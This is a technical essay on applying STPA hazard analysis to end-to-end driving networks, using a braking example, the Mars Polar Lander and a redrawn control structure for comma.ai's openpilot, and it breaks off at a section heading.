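# Hazard analysis of end-to-end models: one network that senses, represents and acts

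## How STPA describes a controller, and what an end-to-end model changes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. The standard manual is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018), two safety engineers at MIT. Older methods attribute accidents mainly to broken components. Fault tree analysis, for example, starts from the accident and works back to the failures that could have caused it. Analysts using STPA instead look for failures of control, where something that was supposed to keep the system within safe limits (a computer, a pilot, a management team) did not, whether or not any part had broken. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), reports that STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, and less so in chemical plants.

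An end-to-end model is a neural network, or several networks trained as one, that turns sensor data into actions. In a car, it turns camera images into steering and braking. Such models already drive on public roads, but STPA is awkward to apply to them. Much of the method consists of finding which part of a controller could go wrong, and an end-to-end model may have no identifiable parts.

### The four steps, with a car and its brakes

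Take a car on a motorway, with a computer that brakes when the vehicle ahead is slower.

The analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept. For cars, *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) lists death or serious injury, damage to the vehicle or to objects outside it, a failed journey and dissatisfied customers. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses an end-to-end highway driving function, and one of its hazards, that the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from other road users, fits the braking car exactly. Listing "the brakes fail" as a hazard would be a mistake, because it names a component and therefore a cause. Leveson and Thomas warn that an analyst who writes causes into the hazards will easily overlook less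 obvious causes later. The analyst then reverses the hazard to get a constraint that the system has to satisfy: the car must keep a safe distance.

The second step is to draw a diagram called the control structure. It shows controllers, the processes they control, the commands sent down (control actions) and the information sent back up (feedback). Controllers with more authority are placed higher on the page. In the example, the braking computer sits above the car's motion. It sends down a command to brake at a certain strength and receives wheel speed and the range to the vehicle ahead. The driver sits above the computer, can switch it off or press the pedal, and sees its status on a display. The diagram shows functions, not wiring, and an arrow for a command means only that the design includes some way of sending it, not that the command will take effect.

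Four terms from the handbook describe the loop in more detail:

- *Feedback* is information about the controlled process that reaches the controller, usually through sensors.
- The *process model* is what the controller takes to be true of the process. Here that means the gap to the vehicle ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing.
- The *control algorithm* is the rule by which the controller gets from its process model to a control action.
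- The *control path* carries the action to the process. It may be one brake valve, or a long chain of networks and actuators.

STPA describes human controllers in the same way. A pilot's process model is usually called a mental model, and the pilot's control algorithm consists of procedures, training and habit.

In the third step, the analyst asks in what circumstances each control action would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen, and they say the list is provably complete.

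| Type of unsafe control action | The braking car |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The computer does not command braking when the car is closing on a slower vehicle |
| Provided | The computer commands hard braking on a clear road with another car close behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The computer commands braking only when the gap is already too short |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The computer releases the brakes before the car has slowed to the speed of the vehicle ahead |

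Braking too weakly counts under "provided", since the computer gave the command but with the wrong value. Each entry is an unsafe control action (UCA) and must include its context, because a braking command is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. The context has to be the true state of the world. "The computer does not brake when it wrongly takes the lane to be clear" is a badly written UCA because the computer's mistake about the lane is a cause, and causes belong to the fourth step.

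That step produces loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe one would not have its intended effect. Suppose, for example, that the control algorithm is one rule: brake when the gap divided by the closing speed falls below three seconds. The car is 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 15 metres per second. The true figure is about 2.7 seconds, so the car should brake, but it does not.

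Perhaps spray hid the lorry from the sensor and no range reading arrived, which is a fault in the feedback. Or the readings arrived, but the software matched them to a faster vehicle in the next lane and put the closing speed at 5 metres per second. At that speed, 40 metres takes eight seconds to close, so the rule, correctly applied, gives no braking. Here the process model is wrong. Or the process model has the correct distance of 40 metres and closing speed of 15 metres per second, but somebody set the threshold at one second instead of three. The car will then start braking 15 metres behind the lorry and must slow at 7.5 metres per second squared to avoid contact, which is hard braking on a dry road and may be more than a wet one allows. That is a flaw in the control algorithm. Finally, the computer may have sent the command but a valve did not respond, which is a fault in the control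 path.

All four look the same to the lorry driver, but one calls for a better sensor, another for better tracking software, another for a different number in the planner, and the last for a new valve. The handbook's running example, an aircraft's automatic brakes, includes a failure that replacing the wheel-speed sensor would not fix. During anti-skid operation the wheel speed can momentarily read zero. The reading is correct, but the brake controller takes it to mean that the aircraft has stopped, so it does not brake during the landing roll.

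An analyst can finish the first three steps of STPA without examining the controller's internals. In the fourth step, the analyst has to explain the process model and the control algorithm separately.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. Both the handbook and Thomas's tutorial use it to show how a wrong process model can destroy a machine whose parts all work.

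Mars Polar Lander had a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs. At touchdown the sensors would send a signal and the flight software would cut the descent engines at once. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, reconstructs what probably happened. The legs unfolded while the craft still hung from its parachute, and the movement produced a short false touchdown signal. The software accepted any signal that lasted for two consecutive readings. In ground tests most of the false signals lasted that long, so the report concludes that at least one leg almost certainly produced one that did. The software stored this signal. When it began to act on touchdown data at 40 metres above the surface, it used the stored signal and shut the engines down. The craft was then falling at about 13 metres per second and would have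 hit the ground at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4.

Thomas traces this through the control loop. The controller received feedback indicating touchdown while the craft was still in the air, so its process model wrongly showed the craft on the ground. The control algorithm, "if landed, cut the engines", was correct, but it relied on that process model. The result was an unsafe control action, a command to disable the thrusters in the air, which led to the loss.

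Thomas's further claim that every component performed exactly as designed is slightly oversimplified. The JPL board wrote that the software was meant to ignore early touchdown indications and that this was "not properly implemented". The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which reviewed the loss separately, found no software requirement to clear false signals before using them. Both findings can be true if the intention was never written into the requirements, which is how Leveson and Thomas describe it. Whether the software "failed" then depends on whether one compares it with the intention or with the written requirements. Either way, the lander could have crashed without any failure of its legs, sensors or engines.

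The lander sent no data during its descent, so the sequence is inferred from ground tests. The JPL board had little doubt about it but could not rule out other causes. The example is also weaker evidence against the older methods than its place in STPA teaching suggests, because JPL's engineers had included a premature touchdown signal in a fault tree before the landing. The hazard was identified but poorly checked. The contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured the engineers. The system test that might have exposed the problem had used wrongly wired touchdown sensors, and nobody repeated it with the wiring corrected.

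The lander is such a clear case partly because its process model was stored in an identifiable place. Leveson notes that a program's process model may be held in variables that its algorithm reads. On the lander, it was a stored touchdown indication, and after the loss engineers could work out how the software had come to set it.

### Three ways to build a driving controller

For a long time, most driving software was a *modular stack*, in which developers build perception, prediction, planning and control separately and connect them through defined interfaces. Perception turns camera, radar or lidar data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, along with the lanes and road edges. Prediction estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed for the car, and control turns these into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure. An engineer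 can log what passes through each interface and compare it with what was on the road. In the braking example, the gap and the closing speed would be in perception's output, and the three-second rule would be somewhere in the planner. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) trace the industry's move from modular stacks to what they call large driving models, which map raw sensor input directly to driving actions.

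End-to-end models come in two main kinds, and Kou and colleagues define both. A *modular end-to-end model* keeps named sub-modules with explicit interfaces, but its developers train all of them together. Weng and colleagues (2024) compared designs of this kind in *PARA-Drive* and found that their interfaces carry different things. Some designs represent the surroundings as a grid seen from above, others as lines and polygons. Some pass on finished outputs such as predicted trajectories, while others pass on "queries", which are lists of numbers that the network has learned to use and that nobody can read directly. A sub-module labelled "prediction" therefore does not always output a prediction in a form that an engineer could check.

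A *monolithic end-to-end model* has no required intermediate outputs. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, described it to Yoshida roughly as one big piece of machine learning that takes in all the pixels and outputs steering.

Both kinds depend on joint training. Call the sensor data x. The early layers of the network turn x into internal numbers z, and the later layers turn z into an action a. Developers often train such a model on recordings of human driving and score each action by its distance from what the human did. The usual name for this score is the training loss, L, which has nothing to do with the losses of STPA. For every adjustable number, or weight, in the network, the training program calculates how L would change if that weight moved a little. This quantity is the gradient, and the program then shifts the weight in the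 direction that lowers L. For a weight w in the early layers, the chain rule of calculus gives

dL/dw = (dL/da) × (da/dz) × (dz/dw)

The error in the action thus passes backwards through the later layers into the earlier ones, which engineers describe as gradients flowing through every part.

The formula has no term for whether z describes the road correctly. Suppose the later layers tend to brake late. Training can lower L by correcting those layers, by making the early layers produce gaps that are too short, or by doing some of each. In a modular stack, perception has its own score, usually based on how far its output is from objects that people have marked by hand in the images, and a planner that brakes late does not affect that score. Developers of modular end-to-end models commonly add scores for the intermediate outputs to the score for the action. This keeps the intermediate outputs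 closer to the truth, but training still adjusts them to improve the action score.

### Why developers merge the parts, and who does it

The idea dates back to at least 1989, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van from camera and laser range-finder images.

The best-known recent defence of end-to-end driving comes from Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, in a post covered by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. One reason he gives is that driving involves many small value judgments that are hard to write down as rules, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly cross into an empty oncoming lane. He proposes letting the network learn such choices from human drivers.

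Another reason is that Elluswamy considers the boundary between perception, prediction and planning ill-defined. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* relates one of the examples, in which it matters to a driver whether animals on the road mean to cross or stay put. An object list with fields only for type, position and speed cannot record that intention, so the planner cannot use it. If gradients run from the controls back to the sensor inputs, the network can learn to pass on whatever is useful. Elluswamy did grant that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at the beginning, which matters a great deal to a safety analyst because finding causes is a kind of debugging.

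Tesla is also the clearest case of deployment. Fortune (2025) reported that the company switched to a fully end-to-end network for city driving earlier in 2024 and for highway driving at the end of that September. The product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), uses eight cameras and is a Level 2 system, so a human driver has to supervise it throughout. In STPA terms, the driver is a second controller above the network. Tesla's *Article 39* page (2026), which supports the company's request for exemptions from European rules, lists the United States, China, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea among the places where drivers can use the system, and gives the total distance as over 6.5 billion miles.

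On the same page, Tesla describes a neural network that imitates good human driving, and counts "maintaining safe distances" among the "natural emergent properties" of what it has learned. The company was arguing that rule-based regulations do not suit its system, so it had a motive to stress the contrast. But if the description is right, an engineer could not look up a three-second rule behind the constraint from the first step of the analysis, because the braking car keeps its distance by imitating the drivers in its training data, who mostly kept theirs.

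Other examples are more mixed. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, has published a research model named EMMA that turns raw camera data into planned trajectories, detected objects and elements of the road map. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites EMMA as evidence that people exaggerate the difference between the two companies. Waymo describes combining end-to-end learning with "rich semantic understanding", and Yoshida calls it a mystery how the two fit together. Even when a model outputs a list of objects alongside the trajectory, the analyst can't assume that the network used that list to choose the trajectory. Nebot and Berrio Perez also discuss Rivian's Unified Intelligence platform and NVIDIA's Cosmos as part of the same shift. Outsiders can inspect a trained driving model in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

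The approach has begun to spread to robots. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a page on a keynote that Elluswamy gave in June, reports that Tesla is adapting the model behind its cars for Optimus, its humanoid robot. It also cites Elluswamy's statement from early 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, were running without a safety driver. Removing the driver takes away a controller in the diagram who might have braked when the network did not.

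### One box or several

An analyst drawing the control structure of such a car has to put something where the braking computer was. According to Kou and colleagues, traditional STPA puts the whole end-to-end model there as one black-box controller, which hides the interactions inside it. They instead divide the model into perception, navigation, and a joint module for prediction and planning, and look for unsafe control actions within and between these. Their case is easier than some, because they study a modular end-to-end model, whose developers built and named the sub-modules.

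The handbook can support drawing a monolithic model as either one box or several. Leveson and Thomas insist that a control structure is a functional model whose labels should describe roles, whatever the hardware. An analyst could therefore draw separate boxes for perception and planning inside a single network, as one might for a human driver. But Leveson and Thomas also say that an arrow stands for information that the design provides a way to send, and nobody designed a channel in a monolithic network to carry "gap: 40 metres" from perception to planning. An analyst who draws one box may have no way to tell a misread gap from a bad braking rule. Drawing several lets the analyst group scenarios under the usual headings, but somebody then has to show that the boxes correspond to anything in the network.

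## Drawing the diagram: finding out what the network replaces

The analyst can decide whether to draw the network as one box or several after finding out where it begins and ends. Developers use "end-to-end" both for networks that output steering commands and for networks that output a path for ordinary software to follow. An analyst who relies on the label alone may draw software that is still separate as part of the network, or draw a separate planner that the network has replaced.

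It is safer to begin with a list of signals and draw afterwards:

1. List every signal that enters the network and every signal that leaves it, with its source or destination, its units and its timing.
2. Mark the signals that the system records, and those that some component outside the network checks.
3. Find out whether the network keeps anything from one step to the next.
4. Draw the boxes and arrows from the list.

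It is easy to miss some of the network's inputs. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only driving model and a training recipe that addresses two known problems, each arising from an input. In the copycat problem, a network that can tell what the car has just been doing learns to keep doing it, because human drivers usually do. The car may then stay stopped at a green light because it was stopped a moment earlier. In target-point bias, a network that receives its route as a series of points on the road ahead learns to head for the next point, even where the safe path does not lead straight to it. An analyst who read "camera-only" and listed only the cameras would leave the route's arrow out of the diagram.

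Recording a signal and checking it serve different purposes. A video log may show after a crash that the lorry was in plain view, but it could not have slowed the car. A limit on steering torque can stop a violent swerve without recording why the network commanded it.

Whether a network has memory affects what counts as an input. Without memory, the same image and speed reading should always produce the same output. The output of a network with memory also depends on what came before, so its memory should be listed as an input too.

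### How far the merger reaches

Part of the control loop stays outside the network, however many functions a developer merges into it. Training does not change the camera, its lens or its mounting bracket. Commands still travel over the vehicle's data bus (in most cars a Controller Area Network, or CAN, bus) to a steering motor and brakes that have their own controllers. How much of actuation the network replaces depends on what it outputs, which varies a good deal between systems.

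The network in openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, replaces more than most do. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) explain how they train openpilot's driving policy, the network that chooses the actions. According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), written by an outsider, the policy outputs a desired acceleration and a desired curvature (one divided by the radius of the turn).

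Ordinary software still has to turn the network's curvature output into a torque or a wheel angle for the particular car. The right command depends on speed, because at speed v a curvature κ produces a sideways acceleration of v²κ. A curvature of 0.002 per metre, a bend with a radius of 500 metres, produces 1.8 metres per second squared at 30 metres per second, but only 0.2 at 10. If the software has the wrong speed, the car can steer badly even when the network's output is good.

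Other networks stop earlier and output a trajectory, which is a series of future positions with a time for each. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo 1 as an open model with 10 billion parameters that generates trajectory predictions for a car. In a vehicle, a separate tracking program would compare the car's position with the trajectory and correct the difference. The control algorithm is then split between the network, which generates the trajectory, and the tracker, whose code an engineer can read. If the car brakes too late, an analyst can tell from the logged trajectory whether the planned slowing began too late or the tracker lagged behind. An analyst who draws the tracker inside the network's box needlessly loses that distinction.

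Alpamayo 1 is also a *vision-language-action model*. Developers build such models by taking a network that already handles images and text and training it further to output actions. The inventory may therefore also include a written instruction as an input and, if the model reasons in words, text as an output alongside the action. Any such inventory will lack some facts about the network. KE:SAI point out that NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1's weights and the code to run it, but not the training recipe or the 80,000 hours of driving data behind it.

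The same architecture can move a robot's arms. Physical Intelligence described one such model, π0, in 2024. It takes camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's joint angles, and outputs the next 50 actions. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 actions a second, and on these the software executes 25 actions before it runs the network again. New images therefore have no effect on the motion for half a second, during which a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres. The controllers in the joints still receive feedback and correct the motors during this time. A diagram with a single box from camera to motor would not show that the two loops run at different speeds, or that only the slower one could react to a person reaching in.

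### Openpilot as a 2022 thesis drew it

Zimmermann (2022) chose openpilot for a full STPA partly because its code is open. The analysis is in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems*, a master's thesis written in German at the University of Stuttgart. The hazards in the analysis include the one from the braking example, a car that gets too close to other objects.

Zimmermann draws seven controllers. One is the driver, and the other six are programs that run in the background on comma's device:

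- *modeld* runs the driving network.
- *plannerd* works out the steering and an acceleration profile for the next few seconds.
- *controlsd* collects information from the car and the other programs, and sends commands back to the car.
- *locationd* estimates the car's position.
- *calibrationd* adjusts the camera images so that they look alike from one car model to the next.
- *dmonitoring* judges whether the driver is paying attention.

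Zimmermann's thesis makes modeld responsible for calculating acceleration, braking and a speed that keeps the minimum distance, which are almost word for word the braking computer's duties. Yet it lists no unsafe control actions for modeld, assigning them instead to controlsd (for braking, accelerating and steering), plannerd (for supplying the acceleration profile and the steering) and dmonitoring (for alerting the driver). Zimmermann aimed to focus on the network by following the control actions from it to the vehicle, but the analysis starts one step after the network.

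The loss scenarios have the same gap. Seven of the nineteen are hardware breakdowns, such as a defective USB cable, and six concern alerts to the driver. In the other six, the plan from plannerd is missing, late or cut short. None of the nineteen covers a plan that arrives on time but makes the car hit a lorry from behind.

Zimmermann's main finding is that the network's black-box character was hard to express in loss scenarios, especially when behaviour changes over time without leading directly to a loss. Zimmermann judges that STPA finds the obvious, generic weaknesses of neural networks but is unsuitable for checking whether errors occur inside one. When an output depends on several inputs, the analyst would have to examine individual variables and data streams, and the possible errors would still depend on how the developer had trained the network.

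The diagram made that difficulty worse. No unsafe control action was listed for the network, so a scenario about it had nothing to explain. An analyst can write an entry such as "modeld supplies an acceleration of zero when the car is closing on a slower vehicle" without knowing how the network works inside.

### Redrawing it for 2026

Comma has since changed much of what Zimmermann drew. In 2022 the network predicted where a human would drive, and a conventional optimiser, model predictive control (MPC), calculated how to get there. In its notes on the 2025 release *openpilot 0.10*, comma reports removing MPC entirely from steering, but from speed control only in a setting called Experimental mode. In the other setting, Chill mode, a conventional rule still sets the speed behind the vehicle ahead. How much the network replaces therefore depends on the mode, so the analyst needs to draw a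 diagram for each.

Comma describes the next stage in *openpilot 0.11*, a release from early 2026. A vision network processes the images and passes data to a small policy network, which chooses the action from the last two seconds of that data. The vision network also outputs lane lines, road edges and the vehicle ahead. The policy does not use these outputs, although they look like the perception output of a modular stack. Comma keeps them for the display, apart from a fallback that uses the vehicle ahead. The diagram should therefore have no arrow from the displayed lane lines to the steering.

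In the notes to *openpilot 0.10.3*, comma lists the signals that the policy combines over time: the features from the vision network, a request such as a lane change or a turn, and whether traffic drives on the left or the right. The list does not include the car's measured speed. An analyst should ask the developer whether the network receives it some other way, because otherwise the network has to infer the speed from the images.

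For the driving network, the inventory might begin like this:

| Signal | Record | Check, or question for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| In: narrow and wide road camera images | Video | Does anything detect a dirty lens or a late image? |
| In: lane-change or turn request | To confirm | Can an old request stay active? |
| In: side of the road | To confirm | What sets it, and can it change during a drive? |
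| In: features from the last two seconds | Probably none | When does the software clear them? |
| Out: desired curvature and acceleration | Message log | Limits in the interface hardware, after conversion to commands |
| Out: lane lines and road edges | Message log | Display only |
| Out: vehicle ahead | Message log | Which modes and fallbacks use it? |

The entries on recording follow from *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, which describes a logger that saves the road video and every message between programs. The stored features pass from one network to the other inside modeld, so such a log would not normally include them. Comma released further versions later in 2026, so an inventory should carry a version number.

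Commands then reach *panda*, a small computer between comma's device and the car's bus. Zimmermann's diagram shows panda as a link that translates messages, and its failure is one of the seven hardware scenarios. But according to comma's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, panda also decides whether control messages may go out on the bus, using a variable called "controls_allowed". Turning on cruise control sets the variable, and pressing the brake pedal must cancel it immediately. In STPA terms, this variable is a very small process model, so panda needs its own controller box.

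Panda's firmware also limits the actuators. On its *Safety* page, comma states that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react, and cites two international standards for the limits. Under these limits, maximum steering actuation takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. Since a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.9 metres to spare on each side of a 3.6-metre lane, the worst command that panda allows could put it over the line in under a second. An attentive driver may catch that, but one looking at a phone probably will not. The rules vary by vehicle because comma compiles car-specific safety logic into the firmware (*Welcome to panda*).

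These limits also can't supply a missing command, only block one that is too strong. If the network outputs no braking behind a stationary lorry, every message that reaches panda is within bounds. This is relevant to a current investigation by the American road safety regulator. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the investigation covers collisions with stopped vehicles, in which eleven people were also injured.

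Even with the right software version, we may not know which diagram applies to those crashes. According to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese article on the inquiry, openpilot controls both steering and speed on some cars, while on others it only keeps the car in its lane and the factory cruise control handles following distance and braking. The article warns that a device that was powered on was not necessarily driving, and that steering, throttle and braking before a crash may not have come from the same system. On a car where the factory system brakes, "openpilot does not command braking" isn't an unsafe control action, because openpilot can't command braking on that car.

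For a car on which openpilot controls both steering and speed, the redrawn control structure has these boxes:

| Controller | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | View of the road, alerts, display | Engage and cancel, set speed, pedals, steering wheel |
| Driver monitor | Images of the driver | Alerts to the driver |
| Driving network, with two seconds of memory | Road images, lane-change or turn request, side of the road | Desired curvature and, in Experimental mode, desired acceleration |
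| Following rule (Chill mode) | Vehicle ahead, from the vision network and radar | Desired acceleration |
| Engagement and command software | Desired values, set speed, car's speed and steering state | Steering and acceleration commands |
| Panda | Those commands, cruise and brake-pedal state | The same commands, if engaged and within limits |
| Car's own steering, engine and brake controllers | Commands from panda and the driver | Torque and brake pressure |

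The car's motion is below them all, and the cameras and wheel-speed sensors feed back measurements of it. The network gets one box because nothing in the inventory yet justifies more. An analyst could draw the vision network and the policy as two boxes, since they are separate files, but the features that pass between them have no agreed meaning that an engineer could check.

### Copied names and missing memory

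A diagram copied from the list of running programs would be wrong in several places. The 2026 code still has a program called plannerd, but the network now produces the steering plan. An analyst who kept the old plannerd box would look for the cause of a bad path in a program that did not produce it. In 2022, controlsd collected data from the car, combined the results and sent the commands. The 2026 code moves communication with the car to a program called card, and the decision whether the system is engaged to one called selfdrived. A diagram of programs would gain two boxes, although the car does nothing new.

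A diagram labeled with program names can also omit physical parts. Zimmermann lists camerad, sensord and the board program under sensors and actuators, but all three are software that passes data along. A dirty lens or a loose bracket spoils the image before camerad receives it, so a diagram that starts with camerad has no box for either cause.

A similar problem arises when several components share one model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver, a Simulator that trains and tests it, and a Critic that evaluates it, all built on one foundation model. It is reasonable to draw them as three boxes because their roles differ. But before treating the Critic as an independent check, an analyst should ask whether a weakness in the shared model could make the Driver miss a hazard and the Critic overlook the mistake.

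Memory is easier to leave out of the diagram because no program is named after it. The earlier openpilot network, which Zimmermann analysed under the name Supercombo, had a recurrent block. Part of its internal state at one step became an input to the next, so information could in principle persist indefinitely. The responsibilities that the thesis lists for modeld mention only what it calculates. The 2026 policy instead uses a fixed window of ten sets of features from the last two seconds. If low sun spoils a few images, their features can influence the action until they leave the window, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in those two seconds. An engineer who replays only the final image before a crash may therefore get a different action from the one the car took.

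Timing errors can corrupt the memory even when every image is good. Comma trains the policy at five frames per second but runs it at twenty, and *openpilot 0.9.9* explains that the software therefore thins out the inputs. Suppose the network estimates closing speed from how much the lorry grows between stored frames, which in training were always 0.2 seconds apart. If a fault while driving shortens the interval to 0.15 seconds, the lorry grows less from one frame to the next. The network would then estimate a closing speed of 15 metres per second as 11.25, and a gap of 40 metres would appear to leave 3.6 seconds instead of 2.7. Under the three-second rule of the braking example, the car would not brake. A diagram that shows only the current image entering the network would omit this cause.

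## Which causes can still be told apart

An analyst who draws the driving network as one box can get as far as the fourth step of STPA, which treats the process model and the control algorithm as separate causes. Two short equations show how combining them in one network affects that separation.

### From two functions to one

Let y be the latest sensor data, m the process model and a the action. The controller in Thomas's basic control loop then consists of two functions:

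m = f(previous m, y)

a = g(m)

In the braking car, f takes in a new image or range reading and updates the gap and the closing speed, and g applies the braking rule to them. The previous m came from earlier sensor data by the same route. One can therefore keep substituting the first equation into itself, and then into the second, until only sensor data remain:

a = F(recent y)

A monolithic network computes F directly. For openpilot's current policy, "recent" means the last two seconds.

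Substitution gives F from f and g, but F alone does not determine f and g, because many pairs (f, g) give the same F. For example, if f outputs every distance in feet instead of metres and g converts it back before applying its rule, the car behaves exactly as before. The same holds for any reversible change to m that g undoes. The division of computation can also range from f only storing the sensor data, with g computing the action, to f computing the action and g passing it on.

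A monolithic network lacks the interface specification that rules out these alternatives in a modular stack by defining which number is the gap and what units it is in.

### The car that brakes at 32 metres

A simpler braking rule than the three-second one might require the car to brake when the gap falls below 40 metres, whatever its speed. Suppose that in tests it brakes only below 32. The car may be applying the right rule but overestimating distance by 25%, so that it estimates a true gap of 32 metres as 40. Or it may be estimating distance correctly and applying a 32-metre rule. An overestimate of 10% with a threshold of 35.2 metres would also fit, as would many other combinations.

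A car that misjudges distance needs better distance estimates, which may mean recalibrating a camera or training on more images with measured ranges. A car with a 32-metre rule instead needs a new threshold or, if it learned the rule from human drivers, different examples of braking.

The wrong fix can pass the test. If the car overestimates distance and an engineer raises the threshold to 50 metres, it will brake at a true 40. But it will still overestimate the gap when it decides whether it has room to change lanes.

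An engineer needs a guess about what causes the overestimate to separate the two explanations. If a vehicle W metres wide and d metres away spans 1,000 × W/d pixels in the camera image, a car 1.8 metres wide and 32 metres away spans about 56 pixels. A network that treats every vehicle as 2.25 metres wide would put that car at 40 metres, the 25% overestimate.

Changing the width of the vehicle ahead can therefore tell the two causes apart. Behind a minibus that is 2.25 metres wide, a network that assumes this width judges the distance correctly, and the car brakes at 40 metres. A car that judges all distances correctly and has a 32-metre braking rule still brakes at 32 metres.

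Even this test relies on an assumption about g. A network trained on human driving might have learned to keep a longer gap behind large vehicles, which would also make it brake earlier behind the minibus. Testing with vehicles of several widths helps separate the two explanations. If the network assumes a fixed width, its braking distance should rise in proportion to the vehicle's real width, so the car should brake at about 35.6 metres behind a van 2 metres wide. A learned preference for caution would match this pattern only by coincidence.

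Sometimes no input can distinguish two possible causes. Suppose the network brakes whenever the vehicle ahead spans more than 56 pixels. One engineer may describe this as an assumed width of 2.25 metres with a 40-metre rule, and another as an assumed width of 1.8 metres with a 32-metre rule. Both descriptions give the same F, so they predict the same braking behind the minibus and every other vehicle. Only evidence from inside the network, such as from a probe or an intervention, could favour one description, and there may be no fact about which is correct.

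### What monkeys have in common with the car

Neuroscientists face this problem with animals, which cannot report what they see. In *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* (Dong, Lengyel and colleagues, 2025), a monkey judged whether a patch of dots was moving left or right of a reference direction. A moving background simulated the monkey's own motion, which biases how the dots appear to move. The researchers plotted how often the monkey answered "right" against the true direction. A shift in that curve could mean that the monkey saw the direction wrongly, or that it favoured one answer.

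Dong and colleagues treat the measured shift as the sum of a perceptual bias and a decision bias. A single curve shows only the sum, so they mix in trials with a neutral background, where they expect no perceptual bias. They take the shift in those trials as the decision bias and subtract it from the shift in the other trials. In one of their simulated data sets, the perceptual bias was −10 degrees and the decision bias was +10 degrees, so the curve for that condition would have shown no shift.

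The subtraction works only if D is the same in every condition, and rewards can make it differ. When Dong and colleagues simulated a learning agent and rewarded it for objectively correct answers, the agent adjusted its decision rule to compensate for its perceptual biases. After about 20 sessions the measured biases had vanished, although the perceptual biases were as large as before.

Training a driving network on its actions also allows two errors to cancel out. A network might underestimate every distance by 20% and brake when it judges a vehicle to be 32 metres away. The car would then brake at a true distance of 40 metres and pass the test, even though its perception and its braking rule were both wrong. If it later judged a vehicle's distance correctly, it would brake at 32 metres, so better perception would make the car less safe.

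### More data, simpler explanations and known goals

More observation and a preference for the simplest explanation may not be enough to tell the causes apart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined both ideas for a related problem, inferring what a person wants from what the person does. They divide behaviour into a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the person in more environments need not help, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of how the person would act.

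Choosing the simplest pair does not make the inference reliable either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest pairs include absurd ones, such as a pair whose planner ignores goals and just produces the observed behaviour. This corresponds to the braking controller in which f only stores data and g does everything. A pair in which the person has exactly the opposite goals, and is bad at achieving them, is about as simple as the sensible pair. The argument depends on the language used to measure simplicity, as they acknowledge, and it concerns goals instead of perception. But their conclusion that an observer needs assumptions that cannot be derived from the observations applies well to perception too. In the minibus test, the assumption was that the braking rule ignores width.

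Control engineering has a version with numbers. Alazard (2011), in *Synthèse de correcteur*, a set of lecture slides, shows how to rewrite a finished controller as a state estimator followed by feedback gains, which play the parts of f and g. One example stabilises a rocket. The estimator compares the measured angle with its own estimate and corrects its angle and rate of turn with gains of 4 and 5. The feedback then multiplies each estimate by 3. One can also choose correction gains of 3 and 3 with feedback gains of 5 and 4. Starting from rest, both versions turn the same measurements into exactly the same commands. (Each also passes part of the estimation error straight to the output, in the same proportion.)

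For a flexible aircraft, Alazard must assign 12 of the closed loop's 24 characteristic values to the feedback and the rest to the estimator. There are at most about 2.7 million ways to divide them, and fewer in practice because some values must stay in pairs. Alazard chooses among them using rules of "good sense", such as giving the estimator fast dynamics. The number of divisions is finite only because the engineer has a model of the aircraft and requires the estimates to represent quantities in that model. An analyst who has only a driving network's inputs and outputs has nothing to limit the number in this way.

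Knowing one half helps to find the other. If an engineer is certain that the rule is to brake at 40 metres, a car that brakes at 32 must have estimated the gap as 40 metres. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a much broader result of this kind. An agent that performs well on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and someone who knows the goals can extract that model from the agent's behaviour. The original proof covers agents that see the full state of their surroundings and act deterministically. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), from Dovetail Research, removes both conditions and extends the result to less general agents, although the model extracted from a randomised agent is less accurate.

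It is doubtful how much of this applies to a driving network, which accepts few goals beyond a route and a lane change. A loss scenario also needs the gap that the network represented at a particular moment, whereas the extracted model describes how the world responds to actions, such as how fast the gap shrinks if the car does not brake.

### Thomas's four classes of scenario

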